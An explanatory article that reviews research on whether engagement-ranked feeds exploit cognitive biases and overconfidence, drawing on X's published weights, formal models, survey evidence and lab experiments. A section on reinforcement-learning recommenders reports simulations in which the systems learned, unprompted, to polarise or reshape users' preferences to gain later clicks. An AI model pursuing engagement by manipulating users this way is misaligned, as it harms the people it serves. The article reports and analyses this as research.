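# Whether algorithmic recommendation systems exploit human cognitive biases and overconfidence

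## How recommendation systems rank content, and what exploiting a bias would mean

A recommendation system is software that selects and orders content for a person, such as posts in a social media feed, suggested videos or products on a shop's front page. Most large social media platforms order content by predicted engagement, meaning behaviour such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and viewing time. They also tailor the selection to each person's past behaviour. Critics argue that this combination exploits predictable errors in human judgement. They say it spreads false beliefs, makes people overconfident in what they know, feeds anxieties about status and weakens the habit of reasoning for oneself.

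Whether recommendation systems exploit cognitive biases depends partly on psychology and partly on what the software does. The software became easier to describe in 2023, when Twitter (renamed X that year) became the first major platform to publish the formula it uses to weigh different kinds of engagement. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan found that the system was a standard one, similar to those most major platforms use, so X is a reasonable model for the others.

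### From candidate posts to a feed

When a user opens For You, X's default feed, the software gathers about 1,700 candidate posts. Some come from accounts the user follows, and others from strangers whose posts resemble what the user has engaged with before. A ranking model then estimates how likely the user is to like, reply to or repost each candidate, among other actions. Filters remove posts that are more than 48 hours old, that the user has already seen or that safety systems have flagged. A last step mixes the remaining posts with advertisements and suggested accounts to follow. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced these stages through the code that X released in September 2025. The 2023 version worked in much the same way, with about 1,500 candidates and a simple preliminary model that narrowed them before a large neural network made the detailed predictions.

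The predictions become a ranking through a weighted sum. If *p* is the estimated probability that the user takes a given action on a post, and *w* is the weight the company attaches to that action, the score is

S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

and posts with higher scores go nearer the top. The two ingredients differ in kind, as Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, point out. Estimating the probabilities is forecasting, and a forecast can be right or wrong. Choosing the weights is a judgement by the platform about what each action is worth. Further multipliers then adjust the sum. In the 2025 code a post from an account the user does not follow keeps 0.75 of its score by default, and a reply also keeps 0.75, so a stranger's reply keeps 0.5625.

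### A worked example

The weights Twitter published in 2023 included 0.5 for a like, 1.0 for a retweet and 13.5 for a reply, according to Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*. Narayanan explains that Twitter changes the weights often, stores them separately from the ranking code and had to publish them separately, and that it had already revised the published file once by the time he wrote. Accounts of the release therefore differ. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, put a reply at 27 retweets, but under the revised weights a reply equals 13.5 retweets, or 27 likes.

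This example considers only likes and replies to two invented posts, whose authors don't follow the user. One post is a photograph of a garden, which the user will probably like but almost certainly not reply to. The other mocks the user's home town.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score with 2023 weights | Score with August 2026 weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garden photograph | 30% | 1% | 0.285 | 0.200 |
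| Jibe at home town | 5% | 5% | 0.700 | 0.275 |

With the 2023 weights, the garden post scores 0.30 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 13.5 = 0.285, and the jibe scores 0.05 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 13.5 = 0.700. The jibe scores more than twice as high even though the user is six times as likely to like the garden post. A certain like adds only 0.5 to a post's score, the same as a 3.7% chance of a reply, so a post that draws only likes can't outscore the jibe.

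The example supports the critics' point but slightly overstates it. A wedding announcement or a request for advice also draws replies. The 2023 formula also heavily penalized posts for negative feedback, such as clicks on "not interested", so a post that annoys people enough to get those clicks loses score. A large weight also doesn't necessarily reflect a preference for an action. Replies are rarer than likes, and a rare action needs a large weight for its small probability to affect the ranking.

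### What X has published since

X's September 2025 release revealed less than the 2023 one about which actions the system rewards. It showed which actions the system predicts, but Bekavac and Mayer found that all 30 weights in it had a default value of 0.0, because X sets the live values outside the code. In January 2026 X published a rewritten system in a new repository, and its owner, Elon Musk, promised a new release every four weeks, as PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reported. The rewritten system ranks posts with a transformer (the type of neural network behind chatbots) adapted from the company's Grok model.

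X published its ranking weights again in August 2026, along with its model configuration and much more code, according to a TechCrunch report excerpted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. The reply weight had fallen from 13.5 to 5. Copying a post's link had a weight of about 20, forty times that of a like, according to Social Media Today. The last column of the table uses the new weights, and the jibe still ranks first, though narrowly. Li and Gao put the new weights into their reconstruction of the 2023 system and found that the order of posts barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.995 (1 would mean an identical order).

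The blog post *A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes the August code in more detail, but its author read the repository with the help of an AI model, so the details are less reliable than an audit's. By its account, the model predicts about sixty things for each post, and the reply weight rises to 20 for original posts when the poster and reader follow each other. That adjustment would raise the garden photograph's score to 0.35 and put it above the jibe. Predicted viewing time now counts as well, at 0.004 a second, so thirty seconds of expected viewing adds as much to the score as a 24% chance of a like. In 2023 Narayanan welcomed the apparent absence of such signals because, he argued, they amplify material that people cannot help staring at but would never choose to share.

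Outsiders still cannot confirm that the published code is the code X runs.

### The biases in the charge

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of human judgement from a stated standard of accuracy or consistency. The errors lean in one direction, so someone who knows the bias can predict them. Critics of recommendation systems most often name the following biases.

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, believe and remember evidence that favours what one already thinks. Negativity bias is the tendency to give bad news more attention and credence than good news. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, says people have this bias because ignoring a threat can be catastrophic. Anchoring is the tendency to rely too much on the first information one receives. Schedl, Lesota and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Cognitive Biases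 in the Recommendation Ecosystem*, give the example of a shop that lists a very expensive item first so that the overpriced ones below it look cheap. Social comparison is the habit of judging oneself against other people, and it is most harmful when the people shown are richer, prettier or more successful than average.

In 2023, William Brady and colleagues grouped several such tendencies under the acronym PRIME. They argue that people learn preferentially from information that is prestigious, concerns their in-group, or is moral or emotional. In a small community this preference is mostly useful, because copying successful people is a quick way to acquire skills and it helps to know who has cheated whom. Engagement-based ranking shows people far more of this information because it holds their attention, and it makes the cues less reliable. A few loud accounts can be mistaken for the opinion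 of a whole group, and X now sells the blue checkmark that once marked notable accounts. Bekavac and Mayer found that X's March 2023 code multiplied the scores of paying authors' posts by four for their followers and by two for everyone else.

The phrase "a stated standard" in the definition matters more than it seems to, because the standard is clearer for some biases than for others. It is clear for anchoring, since the price of the first item has no bearing on what the second is worth. It is not clear for negativity, since a person who reads a flood warning before a cricket score has made no mistake. Social comparison becomes an error only when someone takes an unrepresentative sample for a fair one. Counting the angry or glamorous posts in a feed therefore does not measure bias until someone specifies what a sound judge would have attended to or concluded.

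### Overconfidence and calibration

Overconfidence means being surer of one's knowledge or judgement than its accuracy warrants. Psychologists commonly use the three forms that Don Moore and Paul Healy distinguished in 2008. A man who gets ten of twenty quiz questions right overestimates his performance if he thinks he got fourteen. He overrates himself against others if he thinks he beat most of the other players when he came in the bottom third. He is excessively certain if he would bet a large sum that his score was between thirteen and fifteen, because he doesn't know it that precisely.

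These errors can run in opposite directions. On a hard quiz, people tend to overestimate their own score yet rank themselves below average, because they know they did badly and assume others found it easier. An experiment that detects one form of overconfidence therefore doesn't show that the others are present.

Calibration is the match between how confident people are and how often they are right. Suppose a woman judges 100 headlines true or false. On 40 of them she is 60% sure and gets 24 right, so she is perfectly calibrated on those. On the other 60 she is 90% sure but gets only 45 right, or 75%. Across all 100, her average confidence is 78% and her accuracy is 69%, a gap of 9 points. Now suppose a month of scrolling raises her accuracy to 73% and her average confidence to 88%. Her overconfidence has grown from 9 points to 15, but a study that measured only her knowledge would show an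 improvement.

### Exploitation and by-product

"Exploit" suggests intent. A shop that puts an expensive decoy first because its managers know about anchoring is exploiting a bias in the full sense. Most criticism of social media feeds doesn't allege that kind of intent. Lerman calls the harm "functional, not intended". The systems are built to predict behaviour, and fast, emotional behaviour is the easiest to record and predict. The software shows people more of what drew those reactions, they react again, and the new reactions become training data. A feed can fill with things that provoke envy even if no engineer knows anything about envy. The order of the list also affects the data, because people click more on whatever is at the top.

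Lerman assembles this mechanism from earlier research and reports no new measurements, and one link in it looks weaker than the others. Even if fast reactions are easier to predict, a company can give them little weight, and X gives likes very little. What the heavily weighted actions reveal about a person's state of mind is also open to argument. Li and Gao classify a reply as the product of slow, effortful thought, since it takes reading and writing. In a collection of posts about the 2024 US election, they found that replies made up 33.0% of the replies, retweets and quotes on posts linking to low-credibility sources, against 46.4% for high-credibility sources with the same total engagement. On that evidence a high reply weight should favour better sources. The jibe at the home town draws its replies in another mood. A probability of replying is the same number in both cases, and the sum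 contains nothing that would tell them apart. (Formal models of impulsive and reflective choice take up this problem directly.)

An effect can also fall between deliberate and accidental, and this is probably common. A company might test a change to the feed, learn that it keeps people scrolling by making them anxious, and keep the change. Although nobody designed the effect, the company chose it by keeping the change. Measurements of the feed's output cannot distinguish this from a by-product that nobody noticed. Only internal records of what the company knew, and when, could show which occurred.

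### Three questions for the evidence

Intent matters for blame and law, but the effect matters more to users. Different kinds of study answer three questions about that effect.

To test whether a recommendation system favors bias-triggering content, researchers compare its selections with a baseline, usually a chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts with the newest first. Someone who follows many angry people will see angry posts even in a chronological feed, so only what the ranking adds can be attributed to it. The choice of baseline can change the result. If a recommendation system draws half its posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, its feed differs from a chronological one in both sources and order, and comparing them measures the combined effect.

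*Would users endorse that selection on reflection?* Engagement is evidence of revealed preference, which is what a person's behaviour suggests they want. Stated preference is what they say they want when asked. Someone who watches a stranger's quarrel to the end has shown an interest in it, but may also wish the feed had never shown it to them. Both measures are imperfect, since people also say they like documentaries that they do not watch. But if users consistently say they would rather not have seen what the ranking gave them, it is harder to argue that the feed merely gives people what they want.

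To find out whether a recommendation system makes people's beliefs, confidence or reasoning worse, researchers have to measure how accurate people's beliefs are, how closely their confidence matches their accuracy, and how well they reason unaided. This is slower and more expensive than measuring the feed. Exposure alone doesn't show harm, because people scroll past many posts without believing them. A post can also misinform someone who is glad to have read it.

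A feed can fail any one of these tests and pass the others. For example, it might rank alarming flood warnings far higher than chronological order would, yet its users might fully approve and be better informed as a result.

### The case for taking account of bias

Schedl and colleagues propose that designers should model cognitive biases and, where possible, use them to serve users better. They object to the assumption that biases only harm people, and they support their proposal with three small experiments.

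One of the three concerns the feature-positive effect, the tendency to notice what is present more readily than what is absent. The researchers tested a model that matches applicants to job advertisements, using 336 applicants and 272 advertisements from which they deleted adjectives. The more they deleted, the more suitable applicants the model rejected, although "a passionate dentist" and "a dentist" describe the same job. Substituting adjectives from advertisements on which the model performed well raised the relevance score of 52.0% of the wrongly rejected pairs and turned 12.9% of them into correct matches. Of the three, this comes closest to demonstrating a benefit, but it corrects a bias in the model, and the test did not involve the judgement of any applicant or employer.

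Another study looks for the Ikea effect, the extra value people place on things they helped to make. Of 88 survey respondents who both made and played music playlists, 48 played their own more often than other people's and 18 did the reverse. The study attributes this to the Ikea effect, but people may also play their own playlists more because they fill them with songs they like.

The last experiment, on music listening, found that people prefer artists from their own country, in some places by a wide margin. Finnish artists made up 2.3% of the tracks in the data but 17.0% of what Finnish listeners played. The recommendation algorithm that the researchers trained matched this preference closely for Finland and badly for Australia, where domestic music made up 7.7% of listening but 1.7% of recommendations. If Australians would stand by their preference when asked, a system would serve them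 better by taking it into account.

None of the three experiments measured whether anybody ended up better off, and Schedl and colleagues call the work "first tiny steps". Their most interesting suggestion is untested. Admiration for one item in a collection may spill over to its neighbours (the halo effect), so a music service could place little-known artists beside admired ones to help them get heard. The service would be using a bias deliberately, with a decent motive, and the artist would be the first to benefit. Some listeners would be pleased to have found the song, but those who would have skipped it without its famous neighbour could fairly say that the service had used their bias to benefit someone else.

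## Mathematical models of engagement ranking and biased users

People may spend an hour on a platform because they enjoy it or because they find it hard to stop. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models what goes wrong when a platform cannot tell the difference. The platform in the model aims to make its users as well off as possible, but it sees only how long they stay and treats that time as a sign of satisfaction. Any harm in the model therefore comes from misreading users, and advertising revenue plays no part. The paper compares the platform to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips because a guest has emptied it, when the guest was hoping that somebody would move the bowl.

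### The impulsive and the reflective system

The model splits each user into two decision-makers. The reflective system represents what the user wants on the whole. For each item in the feed, it gets a value *v* and gives up *W*, the value of what the user could otherwise have been doing. After each item, it still wants more with probability *q*. Once it has had enough, further items have no value to it, but it still gives up *W* for each one.

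The impulsive system responds only to the item on the screen. With probability *p*, which Kleinberg and colleagues call the "moreishness" of the content, the item hooks this system and the user moves on to the next item without considering whether to leave. The reflective system decides whether to stay only when an item fails to hook the impulsive one.

A session then has two parts. In the first, which lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, the user is getting what they came for. In the second, which lasts p/(1 − p) items on average, the user has had enough but the items keep hooking them. Adding the two parts gives

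expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Moreishness lengthens sessions and reduces their benefit. The reflective system also decides whether to open the app, and the user stays away if the expected benefit is negative.

The table works through four invented feeds, with W set at 1.

| Feed | Value *v* | Lasting interest *q* | Moreishness *p* | Session length | Benefit |
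|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| More moreish | 3 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| More lasting interest | 3 | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Padded | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |

The user stays for five items in each of the last three feeds, so a platform that measures only session length would rate them equally. But one of them more than doubles the original benefit, and another cuts it by three quarters.

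As the platform makes the original feed more moreish, raising *p* to 0.8, sessions lengthen from two items to six and the user's benefit falls from 4 to zero. Beyond 0.8 the user stops visiting, so engagement climbs steadily and then drops to zero, much as it does when a heavy user deletes their account. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that whenever a platform can change only moreishness, the setting that maximises session length leaves the user with no benefit.

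Moreish content is often also more valuable, though. Suppose an item's value rises with its moreishness, so that v = 3 + p. The user's benefit then peaks at a *p* of about 0.29, and session length peaks at about 0.85, where the benefit is again zero. This user would be slightly worse off on a platform that removed all moreish content than on one that allowed a little.

The harm in the second row depends on *p* being above zero. If nothing hooks the impulsive system and all content has the same value, longer sessions mean happier users, and the platform is right to pursue them. The padded feed also has no moreishness, yet it keeps users longer than the original and benefits them less. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. A gap between engagement and benefit therefore does not by itself show that a platform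 is exploiting a bias.

The model also treats the reflective system's wishes as the user's real interests. Someone who gives the pleasure of the extra videos some weight would subtract less for them. The model also assumes that the reflective system correctly foresees how often the impulsive one will take over, which is why the expected benefit never falls below zero. Kleinberg and colleagues don't work out what happens to a user who is overconfident about their self-control, but it can be calculated from their formula. If *p* is really 0.85 and the user believes it is 0.5, they expect a benefit of 3 from each visit but lose about 1.7, and they keep coming back.

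A platform could learn which kind of feed it has by asking people after a session whether they were glad of it, or by checking whether longer sessions go with fewer visitors. It could also insert a reminder to take a break, since users who were staying only on impulse will tend to leave at that point. The size of *p* on real platforms must be measured, and audits that compare what users click with what they say they want provide direct evidence of it.

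### When people with extreme views share more

Kleinberg models a single user in isolation, while *Ranking for engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2026) models users whose shares change what the next person sees.

In the model, users want to know the answer to a factual question, such as the net benefit of a vaccine, and the true answer is a point on a line. Users' opinions and the positions of posts each form a bell curve centred on that point. Since both are right on average, any distortion must come from later steps in the model.

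In the model, users arrive one at a time and each sees a ranked list of posts. Before clicking, they can tell which side a post takes but not how extreme it is. Most prefer posts from their own side, and all are more likely to click on posts near the top. After reading a post, a user may share it, and the model counts likes and other endorsements as shares. Users share only posts close to their own position, and users with extreme positions are more likely to share. In the simplest version of the sharing formula, a person at the exact centre never shares. A person one standard deviation from the centre shares a post close to their own position 39% of the time, and a person two standard deviations out does so 86% of the time.

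Then the ranking updates. A click adds 1 to a post's popularity, and a click followed by a share adds 1 + η, where η (eta) is the extra weight the platform gives to sharing. The most popular posts go to the top for the next user. η works like the weights in X's ranking score, although X ranks posts by what it predicts each user will do, and this model uses what earlier users did.

A moderate post with 100 clicks and 5 shares has a popularity of 100 + 5η, where η is the weight of a share relative to a click. An extreme post with 80 clicks and 32 shares has a popularity of 80 + 32η. The moderate post leads by 100 to 80 when η is zero, but the extreme post overtakes it once η exceeds about 0.74, and leads by 144 to 110 when η is 2. Once the extreme post is on top, more people click on it because of its position, some of them share it, and its lead grows.

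When Germano and colleagues raised η from 0 to 100 in simulations, clicks went from clustering around the truth to forming two clusters, one on either side of it. Misinformation, measured as the average distance between the truth and the posts people clicked on, rose from 2.4 to 3.6. Polarisation, the distance between what the two sides clicked on, rose from 1.8 to 2.8. Engagement also rose, because users with extreme views found more posts they wanted to share. A formal proof shows that all three increase with η if a post's average rank improves linearly with its expected popularity, an approximation the simulations support.

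"Misinformation" has an unusual meaning here that includes exaggeration, even when nobody fabricates anything. The model doesn't track people's beliefs, so its measure of misinformation matters only if those beliefs move towards what people read.

The result depends on extreme users sharing more. When Germano and colleagues gave everyone the same inclination to share, raising η to 100 instead reduced misinformation from 2.4 to 1.7 and polarisation from 1.8 to 1.3, while engagement still rose. Most users are close to the truth, so when everyone shares equally, most shares go to posts close to the truth. As evidence that sharing is unequal, they cite, among other work, a 2015 study by Eytan Bakshy and colleagues of more than 10 million American Facebook users. Shares of political news were concentrated at the two ends of the political spectrum, but shares of sport and entertainment were not.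 The same ranking weight could therefore do harm in politics but help people find a good restaurant.

The effect of raising η also depends on how close the truth lies to the line dividing the two sides. Nearly everyone is on the same side about whether smoking is dangerous, and the people who are right are far from the line. In the model, that distance makes them eager sharers, and Germano and colleagues found that raising η in such a case lowers misinformation.

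The results also depend on two familiar biases, favouring whatever is at the top and favouring one's own side. Without the first, the ranking would have no effect on what people read. Without the second, both sides would click on the same mix of posts and the polarisation measure would stay at zero, though misinformation would still rise. The unequal sharing that pushes the feed towards extremes may not be a bias. Germano and colleagues suggest that people with extreme views may share more because they think more is at stake, which is not an error, or because they take like-minded news to be more informative than it is.

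The feedback loop has also appeared among real people in the MusicLab experiment, which Lerman describes. Participants rated songs by unknown artists in a list ranked by earlier downloads. A few songs became far more popular than the rest, but which ones did so varied widely between runs with the same setup. Germano and colleagues average over many runs, so their results show a ranking rule's general tendency but not how much any one post's popularity depends on luck.

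### Personalised ranking and a tax on shares

In an extension of the model, the platform sorts users into a left and a right group and gives each its own ranking. A number λ (lambda) between 0 and 1 sets how much each ranking discounts the other group's behaviour. At 0 everyone sees the same ranking, and at 1 each group's ranking ignores the other group. If η is 2 and λ is 0.5, a click and share from someone in your own group adds 3 to a post's popularity in your ranking, and the same from someone in the other group adds 1.5.

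More personalisation raises engagement and polarisation, even when everyone shares equally. It leaves misinformation almost unchanged because it mostly replaces one click with another. For example, a left-leaning user who would have clicked on a post some way to the right of the truth now clicks on one equally far to the left. Sorting users by opinion produces the polarisation in this case, since the two groups' separate rankings would look alike if both had the same mix of views.

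Germano and colleagues propose that governments tax the platform for each share. The platform would then gain less from a high η and would lower it, without a regulator having to decide which posts are false or how the software should work. They suggest limiting the tax to subjects such as politics and health, and they warn that a platform might respond by personalising more.

They conclude that the platform will choose a lower η as the tax rises, but in their basic model η would drop abruptly from its maximum to zero. Each user clicks on exactly one post, so engagement can grow only through shares. If each share is worth 1 to the platform, it gains from every share under a tax of 0.5 and sets η as high as possible, but under a tax of 1.5 it loses on every share and sets η to zero. A gradual response requires a further assumption, such as that each additional share is worth less to the platform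 than the last. Where raising η lowers misinformation, as it does with equal sharing, the tax would make people worse informed.

### Facebook's 2018 change

In January 2018 Facebook changed its ranking to promote what it called "Meaningful Social Interactions". Adam Mosseri, who then ran its News Feed, said that news people shared and talked about would gain some reach, and that news they only read would lose some. Internal documents that became public in 2021 show that Facebook also boosted posts it expected users to reshare and their friends to react to. These changes correspond to an increase in η in the model.

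Germano and colleagues used surveys to test whether people exposed to the change became more extreme. They compared how the exposed group's answers shifted after January 2018 with how other people's did, a method called difference-in-differences. The method is valid only if both groups' answers would have shifted by the same amount without the change.

The Italian data came from the pollster Ipsos and covered 26,558 respondents between June 2017 and June 2018. Before the change, 36% of respondents placed themselves outside the moderate range (centre-left to centre-right). Afterwards, that share rose by about 5 percentage points more among people who used the internet to form political opinions than among those who didn't. The rise became statistically clear in the third month, and the two groups had shown no sign of diverging before the change. Affective polarisation, the gap between warmth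 towards one's own political side and warmth towards the other, also rose. The paper's text gives the increase as around 0.9 of a standard deviation, but its own estimates (a rise of 0.067 on a measure whose standard deviation is 0.57) give about 0.12, a small effect.

The American data came from Pew Research Center surveys that asked people which platforms they used. Among 11,234 responses from six surveys between 2016 and 2019, the share calling themselves very liberal or very conservative rose 4 to 7 percentage points more among Facebook users than among users of other social media, from an overall level of 19%. The lowest estimate is not statistically significant by the usual standard.

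Both tests have weaknesses. The Italian survey didn't ask about Facebook, so Germano and colleagues used reliance on the internet as a stand-in. Facebook was by far the largest social network in Italy, but people who get their politics online also read news sites and use other platforms. The change also came just before a national election. The result holds without the surveys from January to March 2018, but leaving them out excludes only the campaign, not any effect the election had on people's politics afterwards.

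Only three of the six US surveys came before the change, at irregular intervals, which makes it hard to check whether the groups had been moving in parallel. In the estimates with the strictest controls, Facebook users were also initially about 5 points less likely than comparable users of other platforms to hold an extreme position, so most of the 7-point rise closed that gap. If moderate people left Facebook, the same pattern could appear without anybody changing their mind.

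Even a sound estimate would not test the model's prediction about misinformation, because neither survey measured whether people's factual beliefs became less accurate. The 2018 update also gave less weight to reactions from people who were not the user's friends, which Germano and colleagues count as more personalisation. In their model, a higher η and more personalisation both increase polarisation, so the surveys cannot separate the two effects. The results fit the model, but they are weak evidence that its mechanism was the cause.

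### Systems that gain by changing what people want

The models so far assume that users' opinions and tastes stay fixed while the feed changes. A system that plans ahead could also gain by changing those opinions and tastes. Many recommendation systems choose whatever will do best at the next step, but others use reinforcement learning, a form of trial-and-error training that aims to maximize total reward over time.

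Suppose a news app shows a woman one item a day for 100 days. Her interests are mild and varied, and she clicks on half of what she sees. Ten days of partisan items would turn her into a committed partisan who clicks on 80% of them, but she would click on only 40% during those ten days. A system that maximizes each day's clicks would therefore never show her partisan items, and it would get about 50 clicks. A system that maximizes clicks over all 100 days would show her only partisan items, and it would get 4 clicks in the first ten days and 72 in the next ninety, or 76 in all.

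*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) explains that ordinary engagement measures give a recommender system no reason to avoid changing its users' preferences. Even a system that completely overwrote someone's preferences would score well as long as the person stayed engaged. In the paper's simulations, users' tastes drifted with what they saw, and a reinforcement-learning system drove those tastes towards a single point. A short-sighted system pushed them the same way but less far. When the simulated users saw random content, their tastes stayed more varied and drifted in the opposite direction.

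Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, use the term "user tampering" for cases where a system influences people's opinions as part of a strategy for getting more engagement later. Their causal diagram shows recommendations affecting users' opinions, which in turn affect later clicks. The system never observes these opinions, but it only needs to learn that certain early recommendations lead to more clicks afterwards. In their simulation of a political news feed, a standard reinforcement-learning method consistently learned, without being instructed to, to polarise users with its first recommendations and then supply content that matched.

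This result holds only if content changes what people want and the new preferences are easier to satisfy than the old ones. If either condition fails, the system never recovers what it loses during the ten days of partisan items. The system must also look far enough ahead to recover that loss. A short-sighted system has no incentive to change users' tastes, but Carroll's simulation shows that it may still shift them.

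Carroll and colleagues propose that companies check a new system before deploying it. The company would train a model on records of past behaviour, use it to predict how people's preferences would change under the new system, and compare that with how they would change if the content were random. It could then penalise the system for the difference. In the simulation, the reinforcement-learning system scored 35% worse on their measure than the short-sighted one, which scored 40% worse than a system trained with the penalty. Because the penalty is based on the difference from random content, it also applies to changes that people would welcome, such as discovering opera through a recommendation.

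Both papers rely on simulated users whose tastes were designed to be changeable, and neither reports tampering on a real platform. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the extent of manipulative influence in practice had "yet to be measured". Kasirzadeh and Evans note that Facebook and other large platforms have begun to adopt reinforcement learning, which could enable tampering. To detect it, a platform could randomly assign users to a long-sighted or a short-sighted system and measure their preferences without relying on clicks. If preferences changed more under the long-sighted system, researchers would still have to show that it had learned to choose content in order to change them.

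## Laboratory experiments on false beliefs and overconfidence

Simulated users react to a feed however their designers decide. To find out whether real people draw false conclusions from what an algorithm selects, researchers have to control the selection and then test what people believe. These experiments use much simpler material than a social media feed, such as invented creatures or lists of three posts.

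### Learning to sort invented aliens

*Algorithmic personalization of information can cause inaccurate generalization and overconfidence* (Bahg, Sloutsky and Turner, 2025) tested whether a recommendation algorithm could mislead people about a subject on which they had no opinions. Participants learned to sort crystal-like "aliens" into eight categories. Each alien had six visual features, including its brightness, its curvature and the radius of a circle. Grey boxes hid the features, and participants clicked a box to reveal the feature behind it. The researchers recruited 343 people and analysed data from 200, according to *Personalization algorithms create an illusion of competence, study finds* (Dolan, 2025).

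Participants studied 128 aliens, then sorted new ones and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 10. The control group saw all eight categories equally often and was told to open every box. A self-directed group chose which categories to study and which boxes to open. The other three groups studied aliens chosen by an algorithm adapted from one that YouTube's engineers described in 2016. These personalised groups differed in how they uncovered the features. In one, the software revealed features in order of how often the participant had looked at them before.

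The algorithm kept a profile of each learner, with an estimate for each feature of how likely the learner was to look at it. If a learner has opened a feature on *s* of the *n* aliens so far, the estimate is

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

Before the first alien, this gives 0.5. The estimate for brightness rises to 4/6, or 0.67, if a learner opens the brightness box on three of the first four aliens, and falls to 2/6, or 0.33, if they open it on only one. The profile changes quickly at first and then settles. A learner who kept opening the brightness box on three of every four aliens would have an estimate of 0.75 after all 128.

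The algorithm then combined the profile with the features of each of 32 aliens to predict what share of the boxes the learner would open:

predicted share = 1 / (1 + e^(−xᵀBu))

Here *u* is the learner's profile, *x* lists the alien's features, and *B* is a table of weights that the researchers fitted to the self-directed group's clicks. The algorithm kept the 12 aliens with the highest predictions and drew one at random, with each alien's chance proportional to its prediction. An alien with a predicted share of 0.8 was therefore twice as likely to appear as one with 0.4. The other 20 could not appear on that turn. If the 32 aliens were divided evenly among the categories, all 12 candidates could come from only three categories.

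### Confident answers about unseen categories

The algorithm narrowed what people saw. In the main analysis, 109 of the 120 personalised learners reached the test without having seen all eight categories. The self-directed learners, who were free to narrow their own studies, sampled the categories almost evenly.

Personalised learners also opened fewer boxes than self-directed ones and concentrated on fewer features. This is odd, because the algorithm chose aliens to get learners to open more boxes. A platform would probably withdraw a new ranking system that reduced clicks. The learners may have been behaving sensibly, though, since someone who meets only three kinds of alien may need only one feature to tell them apart.

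On the test, the personalised groups' errors departed further from a perfect learner's answers than the control group's did. Bahg and colleagues expressed the strength of this evidence as Bayes factors, which are how many times more probable the results are if the groups differ than if they don't. The factors ranged from about 4 to 30 across the three personalised groups and two ways of arranging the categories. For the self-directed learners, the results were between 2 and 4 times more probable if there was no difference from the control group than if there was one.

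The evidence is weaker on the simpler measure of how many aliens people sorted correctly. In one of the two arrangements, the Bayes factors for the personalised groups were only 1.4 to 2.2, which is close to no evidence. In a separate task, where participants judged whether two aliens belonged to the same category, no group differed reliably from the control.

The Debrief's *Personalization Algorithms Are Quietly Changing How Your Brain Learns, New Study Warns* reported that personalised learners seldom gave an unfamiliar label to aliens from categories they had never seen. They usually put these aliens into a category they already knew, and they felt sure about it. When learners answered wrongly, they tended to be more confident if they had almost no experience of anything like the alien. In SciTechDaily's *How your online feed gives you the illusion of knowing more*, Bahg said that participants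 "were even more confident when they were actually incorrect".

That pattern comes from an exploratory analysis, which looks for trends that weren't predicted, so it needs to be replicated. The ratings also can't give an exact calibration gap, because rating one's confidence 8 out of 10 doesn't mean claiming to be right 80% of the time. But people whose confidence rises as their knowledge falls are badly calibrated on any scale. Unlike a flattering chatbot, the algorithm never praised anyone's judgement, so their confidence had to come from what they had seen.

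### Personalisation or seeing less

The control group differed from the personalised groups in three ways: no algorithm chose its aliens, it saw all eight categories, and it was told to open every box. The instructions probably made little difference, since the self-directed learners did about as well without them. A textbook that covered only three of the eight categories might have misled people just as much. The experiment could have tested this with a group that saw equally few categories, chosen at random, or one in which each learner got the sequence produced by someone else's clicks, but its five conditions included neither.

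Other evidence suggests that learners became overconfident mostly because they had seen less. In *The effects of personalization on category learning*, an earlier conference report on the experiment, Bahg, Day and colleagues (2022) found that how often learners had seen each category was a key variable in explaining their overconfidence. They suggest that people assume the features they haven't looked at resemble the ones they have. In the simulations of *How personalization guides (or distorts) learning*, a model that classified new items by their similarity to remembered ones also became overconfident after personalised training. The model had no motive to believe it was right, so ordinary generalisation from a lopsided sample was enough to make it overconfident.

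Results from a third arrangement of the categories, reported only in the 2025 paper's supplement, also fit this explanation. The algorithm narrowed the selection less in this arrangement, and 38 of 60 personalised learners missed a category, compared with 109 of 120 in the main analysis. The 60 learners were no less accurate than the control group. But the control group also did badly, because some pairs of categories were hard to tell apart even for people who had seen them all, and this could have hidden an effect.

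Personalisation still matters in this account because it caused the narrowing. The self-directed learners, who chose for themselves, saw nearly everything. Whether the damage comes from personalisation itself or from the narrow sample matters mainly for remedies. If the narrow sample does the damage, a platform can keep personalising as long as it mixes in enough other material. Researchers at the University of Rochester tried this in a series of experiments, summarised in ROC HCI's *Can Randomness Fix Social Media?* Repeated exposure pulled people's beliefs towards what they saw, and adding random items to the recommendations weakened the pull.

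Participants had no prior views about the aliens, so confirmation bias, political loyalty and emotional content can't explain why a click-based algorithm led them to make confident errors. But they also had no other way to learn about the aliens, whereas someone whose feed never mentions farming still knows that farming exists and can talk to a farmer. The experiment shows one way that feeds could mislead people, but gives little idea of how often they do.

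### Five rules for a three-post feed

In *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form*, Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen (2024) studied people who already had opinions. They published a longer account of the experiment under the same title in 2026. In the experiment's first stage, 500 Americans voted on 72 short posts, which the researchers had paraphrased from real ones on sites such as X and Reddit. On each of six topics, six posts argued for and six argued against.

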